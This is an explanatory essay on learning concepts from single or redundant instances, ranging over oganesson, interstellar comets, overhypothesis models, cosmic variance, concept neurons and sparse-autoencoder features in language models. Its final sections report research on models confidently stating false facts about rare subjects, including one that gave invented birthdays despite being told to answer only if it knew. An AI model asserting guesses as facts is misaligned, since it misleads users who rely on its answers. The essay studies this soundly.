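Oganesson is the chemical element whose atoms have 118 protons. Chemists defined it this way long before anyone made an atom of it. In 1999 a team in Berkeley, California, announced that it had made three atoms, and later withdrew the claim. Physicists understood both the announcement and the retraction, though nobody had ever seen an atom of it.

A Russian-American team at Dubna, near Moscow, succeeded in making oganesson by firing calcium nuclei, which have 20 protons, at californium, which has 98. By 2006 the team had detected three atoms, and the total is still only a handful. The most stable known form lasts less than a millisecond on average, but each atom leaves several consistent signs of what it was. It decays into livermorium, then flerovium, then copernicium, and the energy and timing of the later steps match what the researchers had measured when they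 made these elements separately.

Oganesson's half-life is harder to estimate. All atoms of the same isotope have the same chance of decaying in the next instant, but one atom's lifetime is a very poor guide to that chance. The Dubna team estimated a half-life of 0.89 milliseconds from three atoms. The usual statistics for random decay give a 95 per cent range of about 0.4 to 4.3 milliseconds.

Theory can also predict properties that nobody has measured. Oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as the gases helium, neon and radon, but Peter Schwerdtfeger and colleagues calculated in 2020 that it should be a solid that melts at about 50°C, mainly because of the effects of relativity on its electrons. Nobody can test this with a handful of atoms that decay almost at once, because melting requires many atoms together.

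Theory also helps with interstellar objects, though they have no definition as precise as a number of protons. Hopkins (2026), in *On the Compositions of Interstellar Objects*, uses the chemistry of stars to predict what comets that formed around them should contain. Comparing these predictions with the two known interstellar comets, Hopkins concludes that Borisov came from a star with about as much of the heavier elements as the Sun, and 3I/ATLAS from one with less. An object's speed is a clue to its age, because old stars tend to move faster than young ones. *The Distribution of Earth-Impacting Interstellar Objects* gives rough ages of 100 million years for 'Oumuamua, a billion for Borisov and 10 billion for 3I/ATLAS. If the last figure is right, the comet may well be the oldest object seen in the Solar System, a possibility CBS News reported in *Interstellar comet that zoomed past Earth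 could be oldest and coldest object*.

Astronomers also borrow explanations from kinds with more members. Seligman (2026), in *Astronomers catch a 'dark' comet by the tail*, suggests that 'Oumuamua's strange acceleration may have the same cause as that of "dark comets". These are objects in our Solar System that look like asteroids but move as if escaping gas were pushing them.

A defender of the redundancy criterion can fairly claim most of this background as redundant information, because the way an element's chemistry depends on its place in the periodic table can be learned from any large part of the table. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used the pattern among known elements to predict an unknown one below aluminium, with a density 5.9 times that of water. Four years later a chemist in Paris discovered gallium, which has that density. The concept of oganesson combines "element" and "118", much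 as "unicorn" combines a horse and a horn, but we also have a theory of what element 118 would be like, which we lack for a "badger with wheels".

### Learning about new kinds from old ones

Most kinds lack a definition like oganesson's, yet people generalise confidently from one member. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain how this could work, using an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. A single black marble from a new bag then suggests that all its marbles are black. The belief that each bag is uniform in colour is an overhypothesis, a general belief about what sort of hypothesis to expect for each new bag.

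Their model has three levels. The lowest level is the proportion of black marbles in each bag, $\theta_i$. The middle level has two numbers that describe the whole stack of bags: $\beta$, the average proportion of black across bags, and $\alpha$, which is small if each bag is nearly all one colour and large if every bag contains about the same mixture. The top level is a fixed starting assumption about $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The model learns the two lower levels at the same time.

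If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are known and the first marble from a new bag is black, the expected proportion of black marbles in that bag is

$$\frac{\alpha\beta+1}{\alpha+1}.$$

The result depends heavily on what other bags are like:

| Experience with other bags | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Expected proportion of black after one black marble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each bag was nearly all one colour | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
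| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Bags were 10 to 40 per cent black | 14 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Kemp and colleagues gave the full model 20 bags of marbles, ten all black and ten all white. After one black marble from a new bag, it predicted that 99 per cent of that bag's marbles were black. A simpler model that couldn't learn about bags in general predicted 75 per cent.

People reason in a similar way. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but estimated that far fewer were obese. They explained that skin colour varies little within a tribe, while weight varies a good deal.

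To learn that bags are uniform, one has to draw at least two marbles from some of them. Kemp and colleagues gave the model 64 marbles, divided among different numbers of bags. One marble from each of 64 bags taught it nothing about $\alpha$, because the chance that the first marble is black is $\beta$ whatever $\alpha$ may be. Two matching marbles from each of 32 bags taught it the most. With $\beta$ at a half, a pair matches 99 per cent of the time if $\alpha$ is 0.02 but only 53 per cent of the time if it is 14. So 32 matching pairs favour the smaller value by about

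$$\left(\frac{0.990}{0.533}\right)^{32}\approx 400\text{ million to one}.$$

A person who had met only one member of each kind would have no evidence about how far to generalise from any of them, however many kinds they had met. Smith could generalise from one coelacanth because he had seen many examples of other fish.

The model also reproduces some findings about children. Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for four made-up kinds of object, using two examples of each that had the same shape but differed in colour, texture and size. After eight weeks, the children saw one example of a new kind and had to choose another from three objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. They chose the shape match 70 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 65 per cent in a repeat, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

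When the researchers trained children on the same objects without naming them, the children didn't extend the lesson to new kinds. But the model predicts that they should have, provided they understood which objects went together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have understood this, or that names play a special role that the model leaves out.

The coelacanth shows how an overhypothesis can mislead. Fish of one species almost always have the same fins, so one specimen is normally enough to learn what fins the species has. By the same reasoning, the second coelacanth, which had no front dorsal fin, should have belonged to a different species from the first, so the overhypothesis made it easier to misclassify.

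### Whether this is still redundancy

A defender of the criterion can say that the redundancy is across kinds instead of across members of one kind. If biologists split the fish species they know well at random into two large groups, they could learn from either group that fins vary little within a species and weight varies more. These general facts account for most of what the two groups have in common, so they are approximately a natural latent across kinds, even if one of those kinds has a single known member.

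This explains well why Smith expected more coelacanths with the same fins. It doesn't explain the content that distinguishes a coelacanth from a tuna, because the rule about fins is the same for both. For fourteen years, what scientists knew about the living coelacanth's scales and colouring came from one fish. Photographs and descriptions copied this information, but the copies depended on that fish, like the neighbours' memories of Grace's fox.

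The defender's best answer is that the unseen coelacanths had the same features. There are many unseen interstellar objects too. At a density of 0.1 per cubic astronomical unit, a sphere the size of Neptune's orbit would contain roughly 10,000 objects at least as large as 'Oumuamua. There may be no oganesson anywhere now, but anyone who repeats the Dubna experiment for long enough should get more. On this view, people with one specimen have a concept of something redundant whose details they mostly don't know, just as people have a concept of dogs without knowing most of the dog genome. Their experience with other kinds gives them reason to believe that the redundancy exists.

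The reply would be empty if it worked for any collection of things. Fortunately, the model gives a way to check. Finding that one member has a feature raises the expected proportion of members that have it by

$$\frac{\alpha\beta+1}{\alpha+1}-\beta=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha+1}.$$

Suppose a particular arrangement of fins occurs in 1 per cent of fish species, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. Seeing it in one fish raises the expected proportion of that species with the arrangement by 97 percentage points. If desks generally hold a similar mix of objects, $\alpha$ for colour might be 1,000, and seeing one red object on a desk raises the expected proportion of red objects there by less than 0.1 percentage points. Learning across kinds therefore supports the concept "coelacanth" but gives almost no support to "thing on this desk".

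However, the calculation depends on which other kinds one compares with. A coelacanth is a fish, but it is also something a trawler caught in December, and such things have little in common. If a defender can choose the comparison after seeing the answer, almost any concept will pass the test. Kemp and colleagues partly avoid this with a second version of the model, which learns how to group kinds as well as what the groups are like. They gave it two kinds of solid object and two kinds of substance, with two examples of each. It sorted the four kinds into two groups, then relied on shape for a new solid and on material for a new substance.

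This version still needs a starting assumption that favours having few groupings. Kemp and colleagues propose adding levels to such models until the top one is simple enough to be innate. Redundancy doesn't explain the assumptions at that top level, so two learners agree partly because they started with similar ones. A defender who answers each difficult example by appealing to redundancy one level higher will eventually be appealing to features of the learner.

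### Whether a kind needs several members

Philosophers disagree about whether a natural kind has to have more than one member. If a kind is just a cluster of similar things, it seems to need at least two. If a kind depends on a property such as having 118 protons, one member is enough, and perhaps none is necessary. David Armstrong took a position in between. He thought that a property exists only if something has it at some time, past, present or future. On that view, the kind oganesson already existed in 1990 because there would be an atom of it later, but it wouldn't have existed if there were never any such atom.

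The biologist Michael Ghiselin argued in 1974 that a species is one large individual with organisms as its parts, rather than a kind. He compared species to the firms in an economy. The philosopher David Hull developed the idea in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). A species begins at a particular time and place, changes, and can die out for good. Hull held that if a species evolved that was just like an extinct pterodactyl but had a separate origin, it would be a new species. An atom with 79 protons, by contrast, is gold wherever it comes from.

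Their view fits the way biologists name species. A species name belongs to whatever species includes a particular preserved specimen, even if that specimen turns out to be unusual. For *Latimeria chalumnae*, that specimen is Smith's stuffed fish in East London. One specimen can therefore fix what a name refers to before anyone knows what is typical of the species.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected in 1984 with the example of an all-female species of whiptail lizard that arises when two other species interbreed. He thought that if all of these lizards died and the same two species later interbred again, biologists might well say that the all-female species had come back. He also argued that biologists can treat a species as a set of organisms and still say everything they need to say about its history.

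The formulas for natural latents apply on either view. Large groups of coelacanths can be the chunks whether the fish are members of a kind or scattered parts of one individual, and we can learn what coelacanths are like from any of the groups. But if Ghiselin and Hull are right, "coelacanth" is a singular concept, and it raises the same difficulty as the concept of a person with a perfect copy. Identical fish that had evolved separately on another planet would supply all the same general facts but wouldn't be coelacanths, whereas an atom with 118 protons there would still be oganesson.

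## The universe: one instance, many regions

The three known interstellar objects are too few to show what such objects are generally like, but astronomers should find more, whereas nobody expects to observe a second universe. Cosmologists still make precise statistical claims about this one, such as how strongly galaxies tend to cluster, by treating regions that are far apart as if they were separate samples.

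Cosmologists need statistics because their theories give only probabilities, not the position of any particular galaxy. Testing the theories properly would therefore seem to require many universes that started from the same probabilities.

### Regions in place of universes

Using regions instead requires two assumptions. The first, statistical uniformity, is that the same probabilities apply in every place and direction. Two regions can still look quite different, just as two runs of rolls with the same dice can. The second, the ergodic hypothesis, is that an average over a large enough volume of one universe matches the average over all the universes the theory allows.

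In a universe that is just an endless row of black and white tiles, both assumptions hold if a separate toss of a fair coin decides each tile. About half the tiles in any long stretch are black, and any given tile is black in half of all possible rows. If the coin becomes more biased further to the right, uniformity fails, and tiles on the left are a poor guide to tiles on the right.

Suppose that a single toss decides the colour of the whole row. Uniformity holds, because every tile has the same chance of being black, but the ergodic hypothesis fails. Each row is entirely black or entirely white, so someone living in one would never discover that the chance was a half, however many tiles they checked. The row's colour is perfectly redundant across its tiles, but the tiles provide almost no information about rows in general.

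Most cases lie between these extremes. If every pair of regions had a correlation of 0.1, averaging a million regions would be no more accurate than averaging ten independent ones. So the connection between regions has to fade with distance. Following the derivation in *Lecture Notes in Cosmology* (2018), let $c(\mathbf r)$ be the covariance between two points separated by $\mathbf r$, which measures how far they vary together. The variance of an average over a large volume $V$ is then

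$$\frac{1}{V}\int_V c(\mathbf r)\,d^3\mathbf r.$$

If the covariance decreases with distance fast enough for the integral to stay finite, the variance approaches zero as the volume grows. In the row decided by one toss, the covariance doesn't decrease with distance, so the variance stays the same however long the row is.

According to *Probing new physics in the era of precision cosmology* (2024), cosmologists assume in practice that well-separated parts of the universe are independent results of the same physical process, and that the observable universe contains enough of them to be representative. If each part is also large enough to reveal the statistical properties of that process, those properties are approximately a natural latent over the parts.

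Uniformity is hard to check because we see the universe from only one place. Someone at the centre of a set of concentric shells would see the same thing in every direction, even if the shells were very different from one another. Cosmologists therefore assume the Copernican principle, that our location isn't special. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Cosmology* (2017) describes indirect tests of this principle, including one that uses light scattered by hot gas in distant galaxy clusters to infer how uniform the sky looks from those clusters.

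### Cosmic variance

Regions are least useful for studying the largest patterns in the sky. The cosmic microwave background is light that has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, when the universe first became transparent. It reaches us from every direction, and its temperature averages 2.73 degrees above absolute zero and varies across the sky by roughly one part in 100,000.

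Cosmologists describe these variations as a sum of standard patterns. Each pattern has a multipole number, $\ell$, and its warm and cool patches are roughly $180/\ell$ degrees across. Each $\ell$ has $2\ell+1$ independent patterns. At $\ell=2$, the quadrupole, there are five, with patches about 90 degrees across. At $\ell=1{,}000$ there are 2,001, with patches about a third of the Moon's apparent width.

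A number $a_{\ell m}$ gives the strength of each pattern in the actual sky, with $m$ labelling the patterns that share the same $\ell$. Standard theory treats these strengths as independent random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The variance of the curve, $C_\ell$, is the power at that scale, and it is what the theory predicts. Because the same $C_\ell$ applies to all $2\ell+1$ patterns, cosmologists can estimate it by averaging the squares of their strengths:

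$$\hat C_\ell=\frac{1}{2\ell+1}\sum_{m=-\ell}^{\ell}|a_{\ell m}|^2.$$

The square of one such draw has an average of $C_\ell$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,C_\ell$. Averaging $2\ell+1$ of them divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{2\ell+1}$, so the fractional uncertainty in the power is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{2\ell+1}}.$$

| Multipole $\ell$ | Rough patch size | Independent samples | Uncertainty in the power |
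| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90° | 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 18° | 21 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.8° | 201 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.18° | 2,001 | 3% |

This uncertainty is called cosmic variance. Emory Bunn (1996) explains in *Calculation of Cosmic Background Radiation Anisotropies and Implications* that it would remain even if an experiment measured the whole sky perfectly. Instrument noise a tenth as strong as the quadrupole's power would raise the uncertainty from 63 to 70 per cent. According to *Likelihood methods for CMB experiments* (2019), cosmic variance is ideally the main limit on data from the Planck satellite up to a multipole of about 1,500.

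A hundred more satellites near the Earth wouldn't help either, because they would all measure the same five strengths, which the missions that have mapped the sky already record redundantly. Extra measurements would only correct errors in the map, much as comparing fifty manuscripts corrects the monks' copying mistakes without adding a witness to the battle.

The power behind the quadrupole is not redundant. Estimating it from two of the five patterns leaves an uncertainty of 100 per cent, and estimating it from the other three leaves 82 per cent. At $\ell=1{,}000$, each half of the patterns gives the power to within about 4.5 per cent, so the two estimates nearly agree. The theory therefore provides a good approximate natural latent at small scales but a poor one at the largest.

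### A weak quadrupole

The quadrupole in our sky is weaker than expected. Krywonos, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on the remote quadrupole field from the polarized Sunyaev Zel'dovich effect*, give its observed power as 219 square microkelvins, against an expected 1,060. With only five samples, a result at least this low would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Even with a perfect measurement, the 95 per cent range for the underlying power is about 85 to 1,320, which includes the expected value.

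So the weak quadrupole may be a fluke or a sign of unknown physics. Dou and Zhao (2026), in *Forecasts of CMB E-mode anomalies for AliCPT-1*, argue that temperature measurements alone can't show which explanation is right, for this or other large-scale oddities, because Planck has already come close to the limit of what such measurements can reveal. They propose using the light's polarisation, the direction in which its waves vibrate, as an independent test.

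Better data can still remove other kinds of error. Herold, Addison and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Full-Sky Low-Multipole Cosmic Microwave Background Temperature Anisotropy*, re-examined five other oddities using maps that hid only 1 per cent of the sky instead of 26 per cent. Two of them became much less surprising, as their probability rose from roughly one in 370 to about one in 22.

### One universe from one place

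Cosmic variance arises because we see only one universe and see it from only one place, as Mitsou, Yoo and colleagues (2019) show in *General and consistent statistics for cosmological observations*. People often give only the first reason. Given uniformity and the ergodic hypothesis, averaging the maps made by observers everywhere in one infinite universe gives the same result as averaging over possible universes. Cosmic variance would therefore disappear if we could see either many universes from here or this universe from everywhere.

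At $\ell=2$, then, we have too few vantage points, but there may be a way to get more. When background light scatters off electrons in a distant galaxy cluster, it becomes polarised by an amount that depends on the quadrupole seen from that cluster. Adil, Koutras and Bunn (2024) calculate in *Circumventing Cosmic Variance via Remote Quadrupole Measurements* that measuring about 100 clusters could substantially improve the test of one proposed explanation for the weak large-scale pattern.

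The sky looks much the same from neighbouring clusters, so 100 clusters don't provide 100 independent samples. To plan such surveys, Adil and colleagues divided part of the universe into 10,752 cells, small enough that the signals in neighbouring cells would be at least 96 per cent correlated. Redundancy can therefore be a disadvantage. Two cells that supply the same information help confirm what the sky looks like from that region, but together they are little better than one for estimating the underlying power.

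Krywonos and colleagues searched existing data for this polarisation and did not detect it. Relative to an expected strength of 1, they measured $1.02\pm2.64$, which is also compatible with no signal.

### Ellis on uniqueness

In *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, the cosmologist George Ellis (2006) treats the uniqueness of the universe as the most fundamental philosophical problem in cosmology. We can't rerun the universe with different starting conditions or compare it with others. He doubts that there can be a law of universes, because one case can't establish a general pattern. He also questions what it means to call the universe's initial state improbable, because this assumes alternatives with definite probabilities.

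Cosmologists partly address this limitation by comparing the real universe with simulated ones. Herold and colleagues, for example, generated 100,000 artificial skies, which show how unusual ours would be if the standard theory were true. But these simulations are not observations of other universes, because their probabilities come from the theory cosmologists are testing.

Ellis also considers treating regions of the universe as "mini-universes". He agrees that there are a great many of them and that they can show whether the same physical laws apply everywhere and whether matter is evenly spread. But finding that the universe is uniform doesn't explain why it is. The cause may have been the universe's single set of initial conditions.

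Azhar and Butterfield (2016), in *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology*, report that most cosmologists and philosophers of cosmology no longer consider this a problem. They point out that a "law governing the universe" can be a law about the universe's parts that also helps to explain its largest features, so such a law need not have universes as its instances. Geologists likewise explain the Earth without needing a law about Earths in general.

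Their best example is the microwave background. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman used a model of nuclear physics in the early universe to predict that the radiation should still be detectable, and astronomers found it in 1964. The prediction depended on laws that people could test on many small systems, and required no experience of other universes.

The comparison with geology has a weakness because, as *What kind of science is cosmology?* (2009) observes, the Earth is one planet among many, and we can find out what is distinctive about it by comparing it with others. Still, geologists could explain a good deal about mountains before anyone had examined another planet closely. The reply succeeds in defending cosmology as a science, but it leaves open Ellis's question about initial conditions. He already accepts that local laws determine how the universe develops once those conditions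 are in place.

### What no region can show

When a property repeats within a single object, the object's parts can take the place of multiple instances. Every sufficiently large region of the universe has a similar pattern of galaxies and a similar mixture of hydrogen and helium, just as every sizeable part of a gas at equilibrium has the same temperature. Even the age of the universe repeats in this sense, because astronomers could estimate it from any large region. But we can't tell from these regions whether other universes would have the same age.

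Observing many regions of the universe can't substitute for observing many universes when a property belongs only to the whole, such as the total number of galaxies or the overall shape of space. In some old video games, a spaceship that leaves one edge of the screen reappears at the opposite edge. The ship's world is finite and has no boundary, yet each small patch of it is exactly like a patch of an infinite flat plane. Someone who measured a thousand patches separately still couldn't tell whether they lived in the ship's world or on an infinite plane.

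Real space might also join up with itself. If it did so over a short enough distance, light would have had time to go all the way round, and we could see everything there is. Otherwise, we may never be able to tell by observation whether it does. Azhar and Butterfield describe theorems by the philosopher John Manchak about universes that obey general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. For almost every such universe, there is another that differs from it as a whole but contains an exact match for everything that any one observer could ever see.

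Observers who met to compare their findings would be no better off, because the place and time of their meeting would have a match as well. This is a stricter limit than cosmic variance, which observers in different places could reduce by combining their maps. (Manchak constructs the matching universes by cutting up and rejoining copies of the original, which looks unphysical, and Azhar and Butterfield say his theorems have had little influence on cosmologists.)

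People who disagree about whether the universe is finite nevertheless understand the question in the same way. A defender of the redundancy criterion can't explain this by pointing to regions that reveal the answer. They would have to say that people build the question out of concepts such as space and coming to an end, just as people can describe a lost fire without knowing where it was.

If "the universe" means everything that exists, the concept avoids the problem that distant duplicates raise for other singular concepts, because any duplicate would be part of the universe. But cosmologists often use the word for the region we can observe. An infinite universe could contain another region exactly like that one, and then we could pick out ours only as the one around us.

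## Individuals and rarely mentioned facts in brains and language models

The redundancy criterion is meant to predict which concepts learners form, so we can also test it by looking inside the learners. Infants keep track of individuals, but how long they look at a toy reveals little about how their brains represent it. Recordings from single neurons and trained networks provide more direct evidence.

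### Neurons that respond to one person

In the 1960s two neuroscientists, Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin, separately suggested that single neurons or small groups of neurons might represent particular things. Lettvin's version became known as the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to a person's grandmother. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the idea was hard to test until researchers could record from people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes deep in their brains.

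Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published the best-known results in 2005. They showed patients many pictures to find out which ones made a neuron fire, then tested the neuron with other pictures of the same person or landmark. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a neuron that responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, landmarks and animals. The researchers varied the backgrounds, poses and clothes, so a shared visual detail is unlikely to explain the neuron's response.

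Some of these neurons also respond to names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites one that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. Another fired for the actress Halle Berry even when she was masked as Catwoman.

In the theory's terms, the chunks are the photographs, the written name and the spoken name, and the patient can identify Oprah Winfrey from any of them. But the letters of her name look nothing like her face, and they carry information about her only for someone who has already learned what she is called. People therefore created this part of the redundancy by naming her.

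The neurons are not strictly grandmother cells, and Quian Quiroga doesn't consider them to be, according to *The Value of Failure in Science*. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and didn't respond to a picture of Aniston beside her former husband, Brad Pitt. If a patient knew 10,000 people and places and each neuron responded to exactly one of them, showing the patient 80 of them would have only a 0.8 per cent chance of including the one that a given neuron responds to. Researchers find responsive neurons more often than that, so each neuron probably responds to several things, most of which the patient didn't see.

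A later experiment gives a better idea of how common responses to names are. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that 86 of 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching written name, and calls these 86 neurons concept cells. The cells already had their preferences before the patients saw the picture story they were asked to remember, so the experiment doesn't show how those preferences arose.

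Neurons can also form new associations. In 2015 Matias Ison and colleagues showed patients composite pictures of a familiar person at a familiar landmark. Some neurons that had responded only to the person soon began responding to the landmark too. This may be how a neuron for Aniston comes to respond to Kudrow. A concept cell can therefore reflect which things a person has encountered together, as well as which pictures show the same individual.

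### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A language model represents each piece of text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those activations by combining patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. It can use only a few features at a time, so researchers can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it most.

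Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a feature that responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Other features responded to Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln and Amelia Earhart. Features for related things had similar patterns, much as the Aniston neuron responded to her co-star. The features near the bridge's included ones for Alcatraz, the 1906 San Francisco earthquake and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in the city.

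These labels describe what a feature responds to most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. So activity in the feature doesn't by itself show that the model is representing the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues also studied how often a concept must occur before it gets its own feature. They checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. For each dictionary, they found the frequency at which a name had an even chance of having a feature. It was slightly below one divided by the number of "alive" features, meaning those that became active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

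| Features in the dictionary | Share that never became active | Alive features | Rough frequency needed for an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | once in a million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

If the pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, and about a trillion to include one for a neighbour whose name appears once in a trillion tokens.

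A model may have a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. The model may represent the others by combining broader features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. The autoencoders' training text was very similar to the model's, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the threshold reflects how the model learns or only how the autoencoders learn.

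### Unstable features and single neurons

Work since 2024 has made it harder to treat such a dictionary as a list of the model's concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one test on Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. Whether a dictionary has a feature for a particular thing can therefore depend partly on chance.

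Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the training 96 times on an older model, GPT-2, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. Features that almost always reappeared were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.18 per cent for those that almost never did. This fits the idea that learners agree more about what they encounter often. However, the unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, so the result doesn't show that features for rarely mentioned people are unstable. As a group, the unstable features covered similar patterns of activation in every run, which suggests that the runs divided up the same information in different ways.

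Some researchers have returned to analyzing the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity can be described with as few active neurons as autoencoder features.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched language models for an equivalent of grandmother cells. They gave seven models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump", covering 200 well-known people, places and other subjects. For each subject, they identified the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across the prompts.

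They tested these neurons most thoroughly in a model called Qwen2.5-7B. When they reversed and amplified the activity of the neuron for Barack Obama, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Trump barely changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. In another test, the researchers replaced the subject's name in a question with "X" and activated the subject's neuron. The right answer was then among the model's five likeliest next tokens for 63 per cent of questions, compared with 2 per cent when they activated a neuron for a different subject. (They chose the best strength of activation for each subject, which may exaggerate the effect.)

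The neuron that ranked highest for Obama usually stayed the same when the researchers misspelled his name, as did the one for Paris when they wrote the city's name in other languages. These neurons resemble the concept cells that respond to both a face and a name. But some pairs of subjects shared a neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. So even a neuron that strongly affects what the model recalls may not be enough to identify which individual the text is about.

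The effects were weaker in the other models. All 200 subjects were popular, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model has anything similar for a person mentioned only twice in its training data.

### Recalling rarely mentioned facts

We can also test a model's knowledge of rare things by asking it questions. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models answer a question more accurately when more of their training documents are relevant to it. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites this work among several studies which found that models are more likely to make things up about concepts that are rarer in their training text.

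Newer models know more, but at least some of them are still less accurate about rare subjects than popular ones. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports tests in which models wrote about rivers, disasters and cars. A Llama model's factual accuracy score fell from 0.58 for popular rivers to 0.25 for rare ones, from 0.72 to 0.43 for disasters, and from 0.53 to 0.32 for cars. GPT-5, a much stronger model, scored highest at every level of popularity. Part of the gap between popular and rare subjects may come from the checking, because the Llama model's scores on rare subjects rose when the researchers checked its answers against more Wikipedia pages.

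A model may also give a wrong answer despite having the relevant knowledge. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines this by checking where the first token of the right answer ranked among possible next tokens when models gave a wrong answer with at least 95 per cent confidence. On questions about obscure subjects, that token was often far down the ranking, with a median rank of 42 for one model and 16 for another. For the first model, it was outside the top 100 in about 35 per cent of cases. On questions about common knowledge, this happened in fewer than 8.3 per cent of cases.

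*PhantomBench* tests models on concepts that don't exist and finds that they respond to these much as they do to rare concepts. If a model's training data contains little about an obscure river, the model may have hardly any information to distinguish that river from an invented one.

### Facts seen only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation for some of these errors. In its opening example, a leading model was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and gave three different wrong dates, even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

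A birthday is an arbitrary fact, because no pattern in other people's birthdays helps to predict it. A model that wasn't trained on the date can only produce a guess or "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen using a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed.

Suppose a sample of ten statements of birthdays has four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three other people. Three of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, and Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, $sr$. Turing's method uses it to estimate a 30 per cent chance that the next statement will be about someone new. The three singletons indicate how many more people the sample missed. The model may still get those three people right, since it may have memorised their birthdays.

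For arbitrary facts, the theorem gives a minimum error rate for a model trained on $N$ examples. With at least 99 per cent probability,

$$\text{err}\ge sr-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

Here $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration (a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those in its training text). It tends to be small after the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

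Take 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of which are about people who appear only once. The singleton rate is 20 per cent. The second term is $2/364\approx0.5$ per cent, and the third is about 1.5 per cent. If $\delta$ is negligible, the model must be wrong at least

$$20-0.5-1.5=18\text{ per cent}$$

of the time. The theorem also guarantees that some perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at most 20.1 per cent of the time, so the bound is fairly tight. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum falls to 7.7 per cent. With 10,000, it is below zero and so rules nothing out.

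The argument builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't allow for questions or answers such as "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of the earlier bounds gives no information once there is enough training text relative to the number of possible statements missing from it. The third term of the newer bound shrinks as the number of examples grows.

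A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise responds "I don't know" would never make these errors, although its $\delta$ would be large. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

The singleton rate is closely connected to the redundancy criterion. If the chunks are the training examples, a birthday that appears only once fails weak redundancy, because ignoring that example loses it. Whether a model can learn such a fact depends on which examples are in its training sample. Suppose two models are trained on separate random samples of text, and a particular birthday appears on average once per sample. Each sample has a $1-e^{-1}\approx63$ per cent chance of including it, so both samples include it about 40 per cent of the time, and exactly one does about 47 per cent of the time. If the birthday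 appears ten times per sample on average, both samples will almost certainly include it.

### Repetition in text and in the world

All these counts measure mentions, which may have little to do with how much information exists about a thing. A film star may appear in millions of documents and a retired bus driver in none, yet they have similar numbers of cells, and in sunlight each scatters more than $10^{20}$ photons a second. Anyone nearby could recognise either of them by their face, voice or walk.

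Likewise, a chemical element doesn't get more mentions just because there is more of it in the ground. The Earth's crust contains roughly 20,000 times as much rubidium as gold by weight, but people write about gold far more often. Templeton and colleagues found that elements with few mentions usually lacked features.

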